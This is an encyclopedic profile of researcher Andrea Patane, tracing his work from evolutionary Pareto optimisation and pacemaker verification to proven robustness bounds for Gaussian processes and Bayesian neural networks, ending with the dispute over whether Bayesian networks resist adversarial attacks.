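# Andrea Patane: from optimisation research in Catania to AI robustness at Oxford and Trinity College Dublin

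## Career in outline and the early work on optimisation

Andrea Patane (also spelled Patanè) is a computer scientist who works on the safety, robustness and uncertainty of machine learning models. He is an Assistant Professor at the School of Computer Science and Statistics of Trinity College Dublin. He studied at the University of Catania in Sicily on a merit scholarship, then took a doctorate at the University of Oxford in the Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems programme. His thesis is dated October 2020. He stayed on in Oxford's Department of Computer Science as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to Dublin, probably between April 2022, when he gave Oxford as his affiliation on a paper, and June 2023, when he gave Trinity on another.

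Patane's earliest papers are about choosing the layer thicknesses of a solar cell, the genes to delete from a bacterium, or the timing of a pacemaker. Most of his later research concerns proofs about how learning systems behave when their inputs vary. All of this work is about how much the values in a system can change before it stops working.

### Some terms from the later work

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output by means of a long list of numbers, its weights. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment starts instead from a probability distribution over the weights, the prior, and updates it with the data by Bayes' rule:

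p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's weights given the data. Weights have a high posterior probability if they fit the data and were plausible to begin with. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has such a distribution over its weights. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages the outputs of the resulting networks. If those outputs differ substantially, the prediction is uncertain.

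A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution defined directly over functions, without a neural network. For example, a GP fitted to temperature readings from nine o'clock and noon gives a mean and a variance for the temperature at half past ten. The mean is the best estimate, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. The variance is small near a reading and grows with distance from it.

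An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. Altering a few pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see can be enough. Testing can find such inputs, but it cannot show that none exist, since even one photograph has more slight variants than anyone could try. Certification aims to compute a bound on the model's behaviour that is proven to hold for every input in a given set.

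### Pareto optimality and how to search for it

At Catania, Patane worked with Giuseppe Nicosia, of the university's Department of Mathematics and Computer Science, on design optimisation, in which an algorithm chooses the numbers that define a design. Real designs usually have several goals and the goals conflict. Take four imaginary solar panels:

| Panel | Cost (euros) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
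| A | 100 | 15% |
| B | 140 | 18% |
| C | 150 | 17% |
| D | 200 | 20% |

Panel B is both cheaper and more efficient than panel C, so there is no reason to buy C. Among A, B and D, the more efficient panels cost more. These three are Pareto optimal, which means that no available design improves on any of them in one goal without being worse in another. Together they form the Pareto front.

Formally, each goal is expressed as a quantity to minimise, such as cost or the negative of efficiency, and these quantities are labelled f₁, f₂ and so on. Design x dominates design y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every goal and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one. The front consists of the feasible designs that no other feasible design dominates. An engineer can discard the rest but still has to choose among the designs on the front.

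With four panels, one can read the front off the table. With a dozen continuous parameters and a physics simulation to run for each candidate, nobody can list all the options, so the Catania papers use evolutionary algorithms. They usually start from NSGA-II, a standard method by Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues. It begins with a population of random designs and ranks them. Undominated designs get rank 1, those undominated once the first group is set aside get rank 2, and so on (panel C above would have rank 2). The algorithm also measures how far each design is from its neighbours in cost and efficiency. It then holds tournaments, picking two designs at random and keeping the one with the better rank or, if the ranks are equal, the more isolated one. The winners become parents, and random changes to them produce children. The algorithm then selects the next generation from the parents and children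 together. Favouring better ranks moves the population towards the front, and favouring isolated designs spreads it along the front.

Clonal selection algorithms are modelled instead on the immune system, which multiplies the cells that recognise an invader, with mutations, and keeps the copies that recognise it better. In the algorithm, each good design produces several mutated copies and only the best survive. Patane and Nicosia also added a cloning step of this kind to NSGA-II in their work on bacteria. Many random gene deletions kill the cell, so simulating only one child per parent would often be wasted effort. Producing several children per parent makes a viable one more likely but requires more computing. Neither kind of algorithm is guaranteed to find the true front, since each returns only the best of the designs it tried.

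### Circuits, solar cells and bacteria

The collaborators applied the same methods to quite different problems, including circuit design. *Multi-objective optimization and analysis for the design space exploration of analog circuits* (2017), which Patane wrote with Santoro, Conca, Carapezza and others, presented PareDA, a program for designing analogue circuits such as amplifiers. PareDA's solutions dominated those of the competing methods, with an average performance gain of 35% to 49%, and it converged in at least 75% less processor time. For one common type of amplifier, it found markedly better designs in 320 seconds.

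*Enhancing quantum efficiency of thin-film silicon solar cells by Pareto optimality* (Patanè, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) shows the whole procedure in more detail. It optimises a cell with two stacked light-absorbing layers, one of amorphous and one of microcrystalline silicon, which capture different regions of the solar spectrum. Thin films are cheaper than conventional wafers but absorb less light, so manufacturers roughen the boundaries between layers to scatter the light and make it travel further inside the cell. Because the microcrystalline layer is the expensive one to grow, the two goals were to maximise quantum efficiency, here the average share of light that the two active layers absorb, and to minimise the thickness of the microcrystalline layer. The algorithm could vary this thickness by up to 30% either way from a reference value of 1,700 nanometres, as well as the roughness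 of the boundaries.

Before optimising, the team tested which parameters matter by changing them one at a time from many starting points and by calculating how much of the variation in the output each one explains. Thickness alone accounted for about 93% of the variation. Two of the roughness values had a visible effect, and several had almost none. Fixing the unimportant parameters saved computing time and also gave a better front. The designs that NSGA-II found in the reduced problem dominated those it found with all parameters free. The smaller space seems to have been easier for the algorithm to explore.

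Optimising for efficiency alone gave a quantum efficiency of 0.604, a relative improvement of 6.71% over the reference cell. That design had the thickest layer allowed, 2,210 nanometres, and nearly every other parameter was also at its limit. The two-goal search produced a range of compromises, from a quantum efficiency of about 0.57 at a thickness of 1,190 nanometres to 0.60 at 2,209. A clonal selection algorithm, OptIA, found a design with a layer about 26% thinner than NSGA-II's and a quantum efficiency 2.3% lower, so neither design dominates the other.

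The paper then turns to robustness, a subject Patane returned to in later research. Factories never hit a specified thickness exactly, so Patane and colleagues imitated such errors by adding random noise to all the parameters of a finished design, with a standard deviation of 1% of each value. They then counted how often the performance stayed within 1% of the original. The most efficient design on the front did so 16% of the time, compared with 67% for a compromise with a quantum efficiency of 0.572 and a layer of 1,239 nanometres. Choosing by efficiency alone would therefore have meant picking a much more fragile cell. These figures come from simulations that assume the cell collects every charge the light releases, and the team left experimental tests to future work.

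The bacterial work optimised genomes. In *Multi-objective optimization of genome-scale metabolic models*, Patané, Jansen and colleagues (2018) looked for genes to delete from microbes so that they would make more ethanol, the main biofuel. They used flux balance analysis, which treats a cell's metabolism as a network of chemical reactions. In a steady state no substance accumulates, so Sv = 0, where v is the list of reaction rates and S is the table of how much of each substance each reaction uses or makes. Many sets of rates satisfy this equation, and the model uses the one that gives the fastest growth. Deleting a gene forces the rates of the reactions that depend on it to zero, which changes the optimum. The evolutionary algorithm therefore chooses the deletions, and a second optimisation finds the rates at which the altered cell grows fastest.

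Growth and ethanol compete for the same resources, and the results for *E. coli* show how steeply:

| Strain | Ethanol (mmol per gram of dry cells per hour) | Change | Growth (per hour) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ethanol | 19.74 | +833% | 0.02 | −98% |
| Compromise | 16.49 | +679% | 0.23 | −77% |

The first row has the higher ethanol output, but a culture growing at 0.02 per hour needs about 35 hours to double, compared with roughly three hours for the second. The second produces a sixth less ethanol but grows more than ten times as fast, and a Pareto front makes this kind of trade-off easy to see. The largest gains also depend on what the model permits. When Patané and colleagues protected essential genes and required a minimum growth rate, the best improvement in the same growth medium fell to 195%. A biologist should probably start from that figure, although it also describes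 a simulated cell.

Patane kept publishing with Nicosia long after he left Catania. Patane co-authored *Design and Characterization of Effective Solar Cells* (Ojha, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), which returned to thin-film cells. Using a newer clonal selection algorithm, the team reached a quantum efficiency of 0.6031, about level with the best of the 2018 designs. A joint paper on engineering yeast to produce lactate followed in 2023.

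### Pacemakers: from search to proof

The robustness score of the solar cells is a frequency in random trials, which may miss a harmful combination of errors if it is rare. Missing one hardly matters for a solar cell, but it does for a pacemaker, and in 2015 Patane was already working on that problem with a group at Oxford.

Patane came to Oxford as an intern, partly funded by VERIPACE, a pacemaker project for which Marta Kwiatkowska, a professor of computer science there, had won a European Research Council grant in October 2013. Kwiatkowska works on verification, the use of mathematical methods to establish that a system meets its specification. *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, an earlier paper she wrote with Chen, Diciolla and others, proposed an automated way to check pacemaker software, after programming errors in medical devices had led to recalls and even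 deaths. VERIPACE, which ran through 2014, aimed to lengthen battery life, since patients need a new pacemaker every five to six years, according to the University of Oxford's *VERIPACE* (2013) announcement. It also addressed "one size fits all" settings, which can leave symptoms untreated and sometimes damage the heart muscle, according to the university's *VERIPACE* project page.

Verification alone can show that a pacemaker setting is unsafe, but not how to find a better one. In *Synthesising robust and optimal parameters for cardiac pacemakers* (2015), Kwiatkowska, Alexandru Mereacre, Nicola Paoletti and Patane instead computed settings that are safe by construction.

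They modelled the heart and the pacemaker as a network of eleven timed automata. A timed automaton is a machine with a few states and some clocks. It changes state when a clock reaches a threshold or when another automaton sends a signal. One component represents the heart's natural pacemaker and sends a signal to the atrium (the upper chamber) at a fixed interval. Another delays the impulse on its way to the ventricle (the lower chamber). The artificial pacemaker senses both chambers and fires when a beat is overdue. Two of its timing parameters could be chosen, one setting the slowest heart rate the device allows and the other the fastest. To meet the safety requirement, the time between consecutive ventricular beats always had to be between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, or 60 to 120 beats a minute.

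The team then posed two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the settings with the largest safety margin, or robustness radius. A setting has a robustness radius of ε if the rhythm stays safe whenever each parameter differs from its chosen value by at most ε. The outer problem is to find which of the settings with the largest radius is best by a further measure. One measure was energy over a simulated minute, counting 2 for each electrical pulse to the atrium and 3 for each pulse to the ventricle. The other was how close the heart's output of blood came to a reference value.

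For the inner problem the team used Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the largest box of settings that contains no setting already known to be unsafe.
2. Ask Z3 whether any setting inside the box breaks the safety rule within the first k steps of the model.
3. If Z3 finds one, try to extend it to a whole unsafe region (if a long delay fails, every longer delay may fail too), rule that region out, and go back to step 1.
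4. If Z3 finds none, increase k by one and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

When the procedure stops, no unsafe setting remains in the box up to that limit. Random trials cannot establish this for every setting in the box. At the outer level, an evolutionary search breeds settings much as the Catania algorithms bred solar cells, except that it always ranks a setting with the full proven margin above one without it, regardless of energy use.

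The team tested two heart conditions: bradycardia, in which the natural pacemaker fires only 40 times a minute, and a defect that slows the impulse between atrium and ventricle. The best settings paced the heart at about 78 beats a minute for bradycardia and 80 for the conduction defect. Energy use was 158 with bradycardia, because the device stimulates only the atrium and the heart passes the impulse on (79 pulses × 2). It was 400 with the conduction defect, because the device has to stimulate both chambers at every beat (80 × (2 + 3)).

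The safety margins were wide, at 240 milliseconds in one condition and 250 in the other. For the conduction defect, one of the best settings puts the parameter for the slowest rate at 750 milliseconds, and the proof covers everything from 500 to 1,000. The usual factory value of 1,000 milliseconds is therefore safe in this model, but it is at the very edge of that range, with much less room for error.

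Evolutionary search also saved time. With two parameters to set, Kwiatkowska and colleagues could solve the outer problem exactly by listing all the candidates, and the evolutionary method found settings that were just as good. With three parameters, the exact method took 12,697 seconds and the evolutionary method took 123. With four, the exact method had not finished after 20,000 seconds, while the evolutionary method took 3,134.

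In the main experiments, the proof covered only twenty steps of the model, and a single heartbeat takes several of those. It also assumed a heart with fixed characteristics, although the team computed safe settings for a range of heart rates and conduction delays. The proof is about a model, and the team left checking the results with cardiologists for later. Patane's work on neural networks faces the same trade-off, since a proof applies only to the set of inputs it covers and a larger set takes more computation to check.

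Running the device itself can address some of these concerns. In *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation and energy optimization of cardiac pacemakers* (2015), Barker, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran pacemaker code on a microcontroller connected to a simulated heart, and tuned the timing using live measurements of its power use. In the same year, Patane won a Valuable Artefacts Prize for HeartVerify, the group's system for verifying pacemakers against heart models.

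A longer paper from the internship dealt with pacemakers that speed up when the patient exercises. Tuning such a device normally takes treadmill tests that many heart patients cannot tolerate. In *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017) replaced the patient with a heart model fitted to the patient's own electrocardiogram, and tested the device on three such virtual patients and on a pool of ten. Because this heart model includes chance, no exact method of proof was available, so they used statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a safe outcome from many simulated runs. Patane gave Catania as his affiliation on this paper, written with the Oxford group, and Oxford on the following year's solar cell and ethanol papers, written with Nicosia.

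## Oxford: proven bounds for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

The pacemaker research used proof where possible and repeated simulation where the heart model included chance. Patane's doctoral work at Oxford applied the same two approaches to learning systems. He did most of it with Kwiatkowska, Luca Laurenti, Luca Cardelli and Matthew Wicker. Laurenti co-wrote all of Patane's GP and BNN papers described below. Cardelli worked on the GP papers and on a sampling method for BNNs. In 2019 he gave his affiliation as Microsoft Research Cambridge on one paper and Oxford on another. Wicker worked on the BNN papers and was first author of several. The later version of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Patane and colleagues, lists Laurenti at Delft University of Technology and Wicker at Imperial College London.

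### Two meanings of robustness

A BNN averages the predictions of many networks, so one can ask whether that average stays acceptable when the input varies, or how many of the individual predictions do.

Suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = wx, and after training w has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The input x can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, and any output of at least 0.5 is acceptable. Since w averages 1, the average output is x, which is never below 0.8. The model's final decision is therefore acceptable for every input in the range. This property is called decision robustness.

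If we now draw one value of w at random and use only that network, its output at x = 0.8 is too low whenever w is below 0.625, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. About 6.7% of draws are that low, and those networks fail somewhere in the range. The other 93.3% are acceptable throughout, and this share is the model's probabilistic robustness.

In general, let T be the set of inputs and S the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is

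P_safe(T, S) = Prob(f_w(x) ∈ S for every x in T),

where the weights w come from the posterior. Decision robustness requires that ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T, where ŷ(x) is the model's final decision. For a numerical prediction, ŷ is usually the average output. For classification, it is the class with the highest average probability.

Decision robustness is the relevant measure for someone who acts only on the averaged prediction. Probabilistic robustness also reflects the uncertainty in the model's weights. If the standard deviation of w doubled to 0.5, the average output would not change, but the share of failing networks would rise to about 23%.

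### Guarantees for Gaussian processes

A GP is easier to analyse than a BNN because its mean and variance have exact formulas. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) bounded the probability that a function drawn from a GP changes by more than a threshold δ somewhere near a given input.

The variance formula gives the chance of a large change at any one point. But the neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, and a large change somewhere among them is more likely than a large change at one particular point. The Borell-TIS inequality deals with all the points together. If m is the expected size of the largest change in the neighbourhood, and σ is the largest standard deviation of the change at any point, then for δ > m

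P(largest change > δ) ≤ exp(−(δ − m)² / 2σ²).

For example, with m = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the chance of a change above 0.5 is at most 1.1%, and the chance of one above 0.6 is at most 0.03%. This version covers changes in one direction. The full bound doubles it to cover both directions and, if the model has several outputs, adds up the results across them.

The remaining step is to find safe values for m and σ. In slides on the paper, Patane, Cardelli and colleagues outlined how they bounded m with the Dudley entropy integral, which depends on how much the function can vary across the neighbourhood, and the other quantities with interval arithmetic.

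They also applied the method to neural networks, using the known result that a fully connected BNN behaves like a particular GP as its layers become infinitely wide. This let them analyse small features in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Real networks have finite width, however, and Patane and his co-authors acknowledged in their next paper that nobody could compute the error in the GP result for such networks.

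Patane's thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Gaussian Processes* (2020), covers both meanings of robustness. The first part develops the Borell-TIS approach. The second part is about the model's decision and uses branch and bound to find the lowest and highest predictions over a region of inputs.

Suppose the lowest prediction over a region has to be at least 0.5. Branch and bound first computes a rough range for this minimum, say 0.4 to 0.6, which is too wide to show whether the requirement is met. It then splits the region in two and computes a range for each half. If the minimum is between 0.52 and 0.58 in the left half and at least 0.7 in the right, the overall minimum must be in the left half and at least 0.52, so the requirement is met and the search can stop. For a more precise answer, the algorithm splits the left half again and ignores the right.

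Patane proved that this process ends after finitely many steps with an answer within ε of the true value, for any ε > 0 chosen in advance. Stopping it early still gives valid bounds, though wider ones. The proof does not guarantee a small number of steps, and splitting a region with many input dimensions can take a very long time.

The European Union funded the doctorate through AffecTech, a training network on personal technologies for emotional health, and the same grant supported the BNN papers of 2019 and 2020. The thesis therefore tests its methods on three datasets for recognising emotions from physiological signals such as heart rate. GPs with carefully designed priors were competitive with the best models for this task. Patane argued that clinical systems that interact with people need both verification and an explanation of their predictions.

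*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patane, Blaas and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest published account of the branch-and-bound work, covering both numerical prediction and classification. Its experiments, which included spam detection, MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar collection of clothing images), suggested that a GP becomes more robust as the approximation to its posterior becomes more accurate. If so, using a rougher approximation to save computation may make a model easier to attack as well as making its uncertainty estimates less accurate.

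### Estimating robustness by sampling networks

BNNs have no exact formula for the posterior or the outputs. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore estimated probabilistic robustness by sampling. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives an ordinary network, and existing verification software can check whether any input in the region changes its output too much. They repeated this for many draws and calculated the share of networks that passed.

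The number of draws depends on the precision required. If the estimate may be wrong by more than θ with probability at most γ, a standard result called the Chernoff bound says that

n > ln(2/γ) / 2θ²

draws are enough. Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which gives 292 networks. A different bound needs fewer when nearly all networks pass or nearly all fail, at most 181 if the probability is clearly above 0.9. Their program checked after every draw whether it could stop, which saved a lot of time because each draw required a separate verification. An image took two minutes on average.

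For the one-weight model, where the true value is 0.933, an estimate of 0.87 would be within the permitted error, and up to 7.5% of estimates could fall outside it. Such estimates may be good enough for comparing models, but they are not proofs.

The verification software also limited the experiments. On MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues could let it vary only a small part of each image. For larger tests, including a traffic-sign network with over four million weights, they used known attacks instead of verification. A network that withstands those attacks could still fail against a different one, so these results are weaker than the word "guarantees" suggests.

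### Adding up boxes of weights

The following year, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues replaced the estimate with a proven lower bound in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They checked boxes of weights instead of one network at a time. A box gives each weight a range of values, so it contains infinitely many networks.

The algorithm draws a set of weights from the posterior and builds a box around it, which is wider for weights that are more uncertain. It then computes a range that must contain the output of every network in the box for every input in T. If the whole range is acceptable, the algorithm keeps the box. After many draws, it merges the boxes that overlap and adds up their posterior probability. The total cannot be higher than the true probabilistic robustness, because every network in the kept boxes is safe.

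Bound propagation computes the range of outputs one layer at a time. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight. If a weight is between −1 and 2 and an input is between 3 and 4, the smallest and largest products occur at the ends of those ranges. Multiplying the ends gives −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product is between −4 and 8. Adding up such ranges gives a range for the neuron's total. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both ends of that range gives the range to pass on to the next layer.

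The one-weight model shows how the total builds up:

| Range of w | Range of outputs | Safe? | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.60 to 1.50 | Yes | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.90 | No | not counted | 0.683 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.90 | Yes | 0.092 | 0.775 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 | 1.00 to 2.10 | Yes | 0.157 | 0.932 |

The range from 0.50 to 0.75 fails even though half of it is safe, and only a smaller box recovers the safe half. The final total of 0.932 is slightly below the true 0.933 because no box covers values above 1.75.

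Wicker and colleagues also tried a version that bounds each layer with sloping lines instead of fixed intervals. This approximates the network more closely, but on an aircraft collision-avoidance network it took about five times as long to produce slightly better bounds.

Their published probabilities are unreliable, though. They reported lower bounds of at least 0.97 for all four safety properties of the collision-avoidance network. Ben Batten, Mehran Hosseini and Alessio Lomuscio, of Imperial College London and King's College London, later found that the accompanying code added up the boxes incorrectly. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), their paper, reported that this had produced large overestimates. The three researchers also asked two experts to check that part of the code without telling them about the error, and both found it.

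Suppose a network has two weights and there are two safe boxes that do not overlap in either weight. If each weight has a 30% chance of being in its range for a given box, each box has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the correct total is 0.18. The code added the probabilities for each weight before multiplying, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That figure includes networks with one weight from each box, which the algorithm never checked. The method described in the paper is correct, and Batten and colleagues fixed the code before comparing it with their own.

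### Upper bounds, decisions and aircraft

A lower bound of 0.4 could mean that the network is fragile or that the method missed many safe weights. In a preprint of *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) added upper bounds, which help distinguish these cases. To compute an upper bound, they look for boxes of weights in which every network fails and subtract the probability of those boxes from 1.

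The preprint also extended the method to decision robustness. Here the aim is to bound the average predicted probability, so the boxes do not have to be safe. Suppose the boxes cover 90% of the posterior, and every network in them gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8. The remaining networks could give it zero, so the average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No other class can then have a higher average, so the decision is certified.

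The largest test used 40 small BNNs that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and computed both bounds for each, which took 61 hours. They called a region safe if probabilistic robustness was provably above 0.98, and unsafe if it was provably below 0.05. 74% of the regions were safe, about 21% were unsafe, and the rest were undecided. The system's accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not certifiably robust. The share of regions certified safe was lowest for advice to turn sharply, at 53% to 55%, perhaps because the training data contained fewer such cases.

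Images were much harder to certify. On a traffic-sign task with only two classes, an ordinarily trained BNN reached 98% accuracy, but the method could not certify any images. After training designed to make certification easier, the method certified 53.8% of 250 test images against very small changes, but accuracy fell to 72%. Wicker and colleagues said this was too low for real use.

A controller makes a sequence of predictions, and each one affects the next. In 2021 Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and three colleagues adapted the box method to such sequences with a recursive calculation over the states of the controlled system. Later work built on this method to certify reach-avoid properties, meaning that the system reaches a target without passing through an unsafe state.

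### Why the bounds become loose, and two replies

Boxes work well with one weight because a single interval can hold most of the probability. With several independent weights, the probabilities multiply. A range of one standard deviation either side of the mean holds 68.3% of the probability for one weight, but a box of such ranges holds only 47% for two weights and 2% for ten. Even with ranges of three standard deviations, a box for 1,000 weights holds about 7%. Adding more boxes of the same size does not solve this, since the number required grows exponentially, as Batten and colleagues showed.

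Larger boxes hold more probability but are harder to certify. Bound propagation treats quantities as if they varied independently, even when they depend on the same input. If a is between 0 and 1, for instance, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. These errors grow from layer to layer, until the computed range includes unacceptable outputs that no network in the box can produce. For the same reason, the BNN bounds, unlike those for GPs, may not converge to the true value however many boxes one samples.

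Batten and colleagues kept the boxes but chose their sizes better. Once a box passes the check, their first algorithm keeps enlarging it until the box no longer passes. In the one-weight model, a box centred on 1 could grow to span 0.625 to 1.375, which holds 0.866 of the probability. Their second algorithm uses the network's gradient to find which changes in the weights move the output away from the unacceptable region, and extends the box further in that direction, here towards larger values of w. If the box grows twice as fast upwards as downwards, it can span 0.625 to 1.75. This single box holds 0.932 of the probability, which took three boxes before.

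They put the improvement at up to 40%. These are some of their average lower bounds for MNIST, as percentages, with the corrected 2020 code in the third column:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Largest change to a pixel | 2020 method | Enlarged boxes | Enlarged using the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
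| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bounds more than doubled for networks with one hidden layer but barely improved for those with two. These networks came from the 2020 paper, and their weights had standard deviations of only about 0.00001. They were therefore close to ordinary networks with fixed weights, which makes it easier to certify boxes that are large relative to the posterior. For this reason, Batten and colleagues trained two more networks with about a hundred times as much variation, and their algorithms improved on the 2020 method there too.

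Patane and Laurenti had already taken a different approach to decision robustness. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, wrote that dividing up the weights, as the 2020 method does, works only for small networks or those with little uncertainty. Their alternative averages over the weights of one layer at a time, starting from the output. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when layer k has the values z. The function for the layer before it is

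V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(φ(W_{k−1}z))],

where φ is the activation function, W_{k−1} contains the random weights between the two layers, and E is the average over those weights. (The formula leaves out the constant that each neuron adds.) The algorithm cannot compute these functions exactly for a large network, so it encloses each one between simpler functions made of straight pieces. At the input layer, the result is a proven range for the final decision.

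This calculation is exact in the one-weight model. The average of wx is x, so the lowest average is 0.8. Using a box of weights from 0.75 to 1.25 would assign every network inside it the box's worst output, 0.6.

The improvement was large for numerical predictions. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on an artificial dataset, BNN-DP's upper and lower bounds on the average output were 0.109 apart on average, compared with 101 for an earlier method by Berrada and colleagues. The earlier bounds were wider even though that method ignored all weights more than three standard deviations from their means, which leaves out 99.9% of the posterior for a network with two layers of 48 neurons. BNN-DP also certified robustness to larger image changes for fully connected networks, but the earlier method did slightly better on convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images.

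BNN-DP does not bound probabilistic robustness, and the algorithms of Batten and colleagues do not address decision robustness. In the later version of their paper, Wicker and colleagues defended the box method by arguing that it handles both kinds of robustness and can use any improved form of bound propagation. They also extended the experiments to medical images with more than 16,000 input values.

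## The dispute over whether Bayesian neural networks resist attack by themselves

Proven bounds are slow to compute, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. Such bounds would matter less if averaging over many networks were enough to make BNNs resist attack. Patane, Laurenti and Wicker argued for this in 2020, together with Ginevra Carbone and Luca Bortolussi of the University of Trieste and Guido Sanguinetti of the University of Edinburgh. Four years later, a group at New York University repeated the experiments and found almost no resistance.

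### Why the gradients might cancel

Many attacks on neural networks use the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient of the loss shows which small changes to the input would raise it fastest, and the attack makes those changes. Against a BNN, the attacker can average the gradient over networks drawn from the posterior. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that under certain conditions this average is zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. Their argument runs as follows:

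1. The data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and the digits occupy only a thin sheet among them.
2. The network is very large and the data are plentiful, so training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface. The loss then does not change along the surface, and any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it.
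3. The data do not determine what the network does away from the surface. For every network that fits them, another fits equally well and has the opposite perpendicular gradient.
4. The prior favours neither network and the posterior is exact. Both therefore get the same weight, and their gradients cancel.

Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all the data. The networks x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ give identical outputs on every data point, but their gradients in the x₂ direction are +3 and −3. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3. An attacker can exploit either network alone, but the average of their outputs stays at x₁. The argument therefore supports decision robustness, but probabilistic robustness could still be low.

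Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that no real network meets these conditions, and that they had no rigorous way to tell how close one comes. They also pointed out that some attacks use only the sign of the gradient. A tiny average gradient could still guide such an attack if its sign were right.

### The experiments and the longer paper

They therefore tested BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using two ways to approximate the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference (VI) fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, which takes less computation. With both methods, the average gradient shrank as the team included more networks, and it settled near zero at about 100 networks.

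The team then attacked 500 test images, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. With HMC on MNIST, the BNN still classified 96% of the images correctly after a one-step attack and 97% after a stronger, multi-step attack. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy further, to 85%. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, noise lowered accuracy more than either attack did. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, but a faulty attack could produce the same pattern.

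They also compared more than a thousand network designs. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. The relationship reversed with HMC, as the theory suggests, but not with VI.

The same six researchers extended the theory in a longer version of the paper. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) described the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. The 2020 paper had shown that each network has a mirror image, but cancellation also requires the posterior to give the set of networks with a given gradient the same probability as the set with the opposite gradient. The longer paper proved that the average gradient vanishes for infinitely wide BNNs whose data lie on a flat surface through the origin.

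The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN behaves like a GP. A GP's average prediction at x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points xᵢ. In the simplest case, each similarity depends only on the product x·xᵢ. If v is a small step perpendicular to the surface, then v·xᵢ = 0 for every training point, so

(x + v)·xᵢ = x·xᵢ + v·xᵢ = x·xᵢ,

and the prediction does not change. On a curved surface, no single direction is perpendicular to all the data. Bortolussi and colleagues expected the result to hold approximately there, because with many measures of similarity only nearby training points have much influence.

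They also added a comparison with ordinary networks, which the attack table in the 2020 paper lacked. On MNIST, with the same limit on pixel changes, the many-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.4% to 33.4%. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 50.8% for the BNN trained with VI, and from 91.4% to 86.4% for the one trained with HMC. BNNs also did better against an attack that queries the model without needing its gradients.

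### The objection from New York University

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested BNNs on three tasks: classifying attacked images, using the model's uncertainty to detect attacked images, and using it to detect images of an unfamiliar kind. Yunzhen Feng and Tim Rudner wrote the paper with Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe. They trained BNNs with HMC and three cheaper methods, and allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These are some of the accuracies they measured on the first task, in per cent:

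| Dataset | Network | No attack | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BNN (HMC) | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| FashionMNIST | BNN (HMC) | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BNN (VI) | 94.8 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

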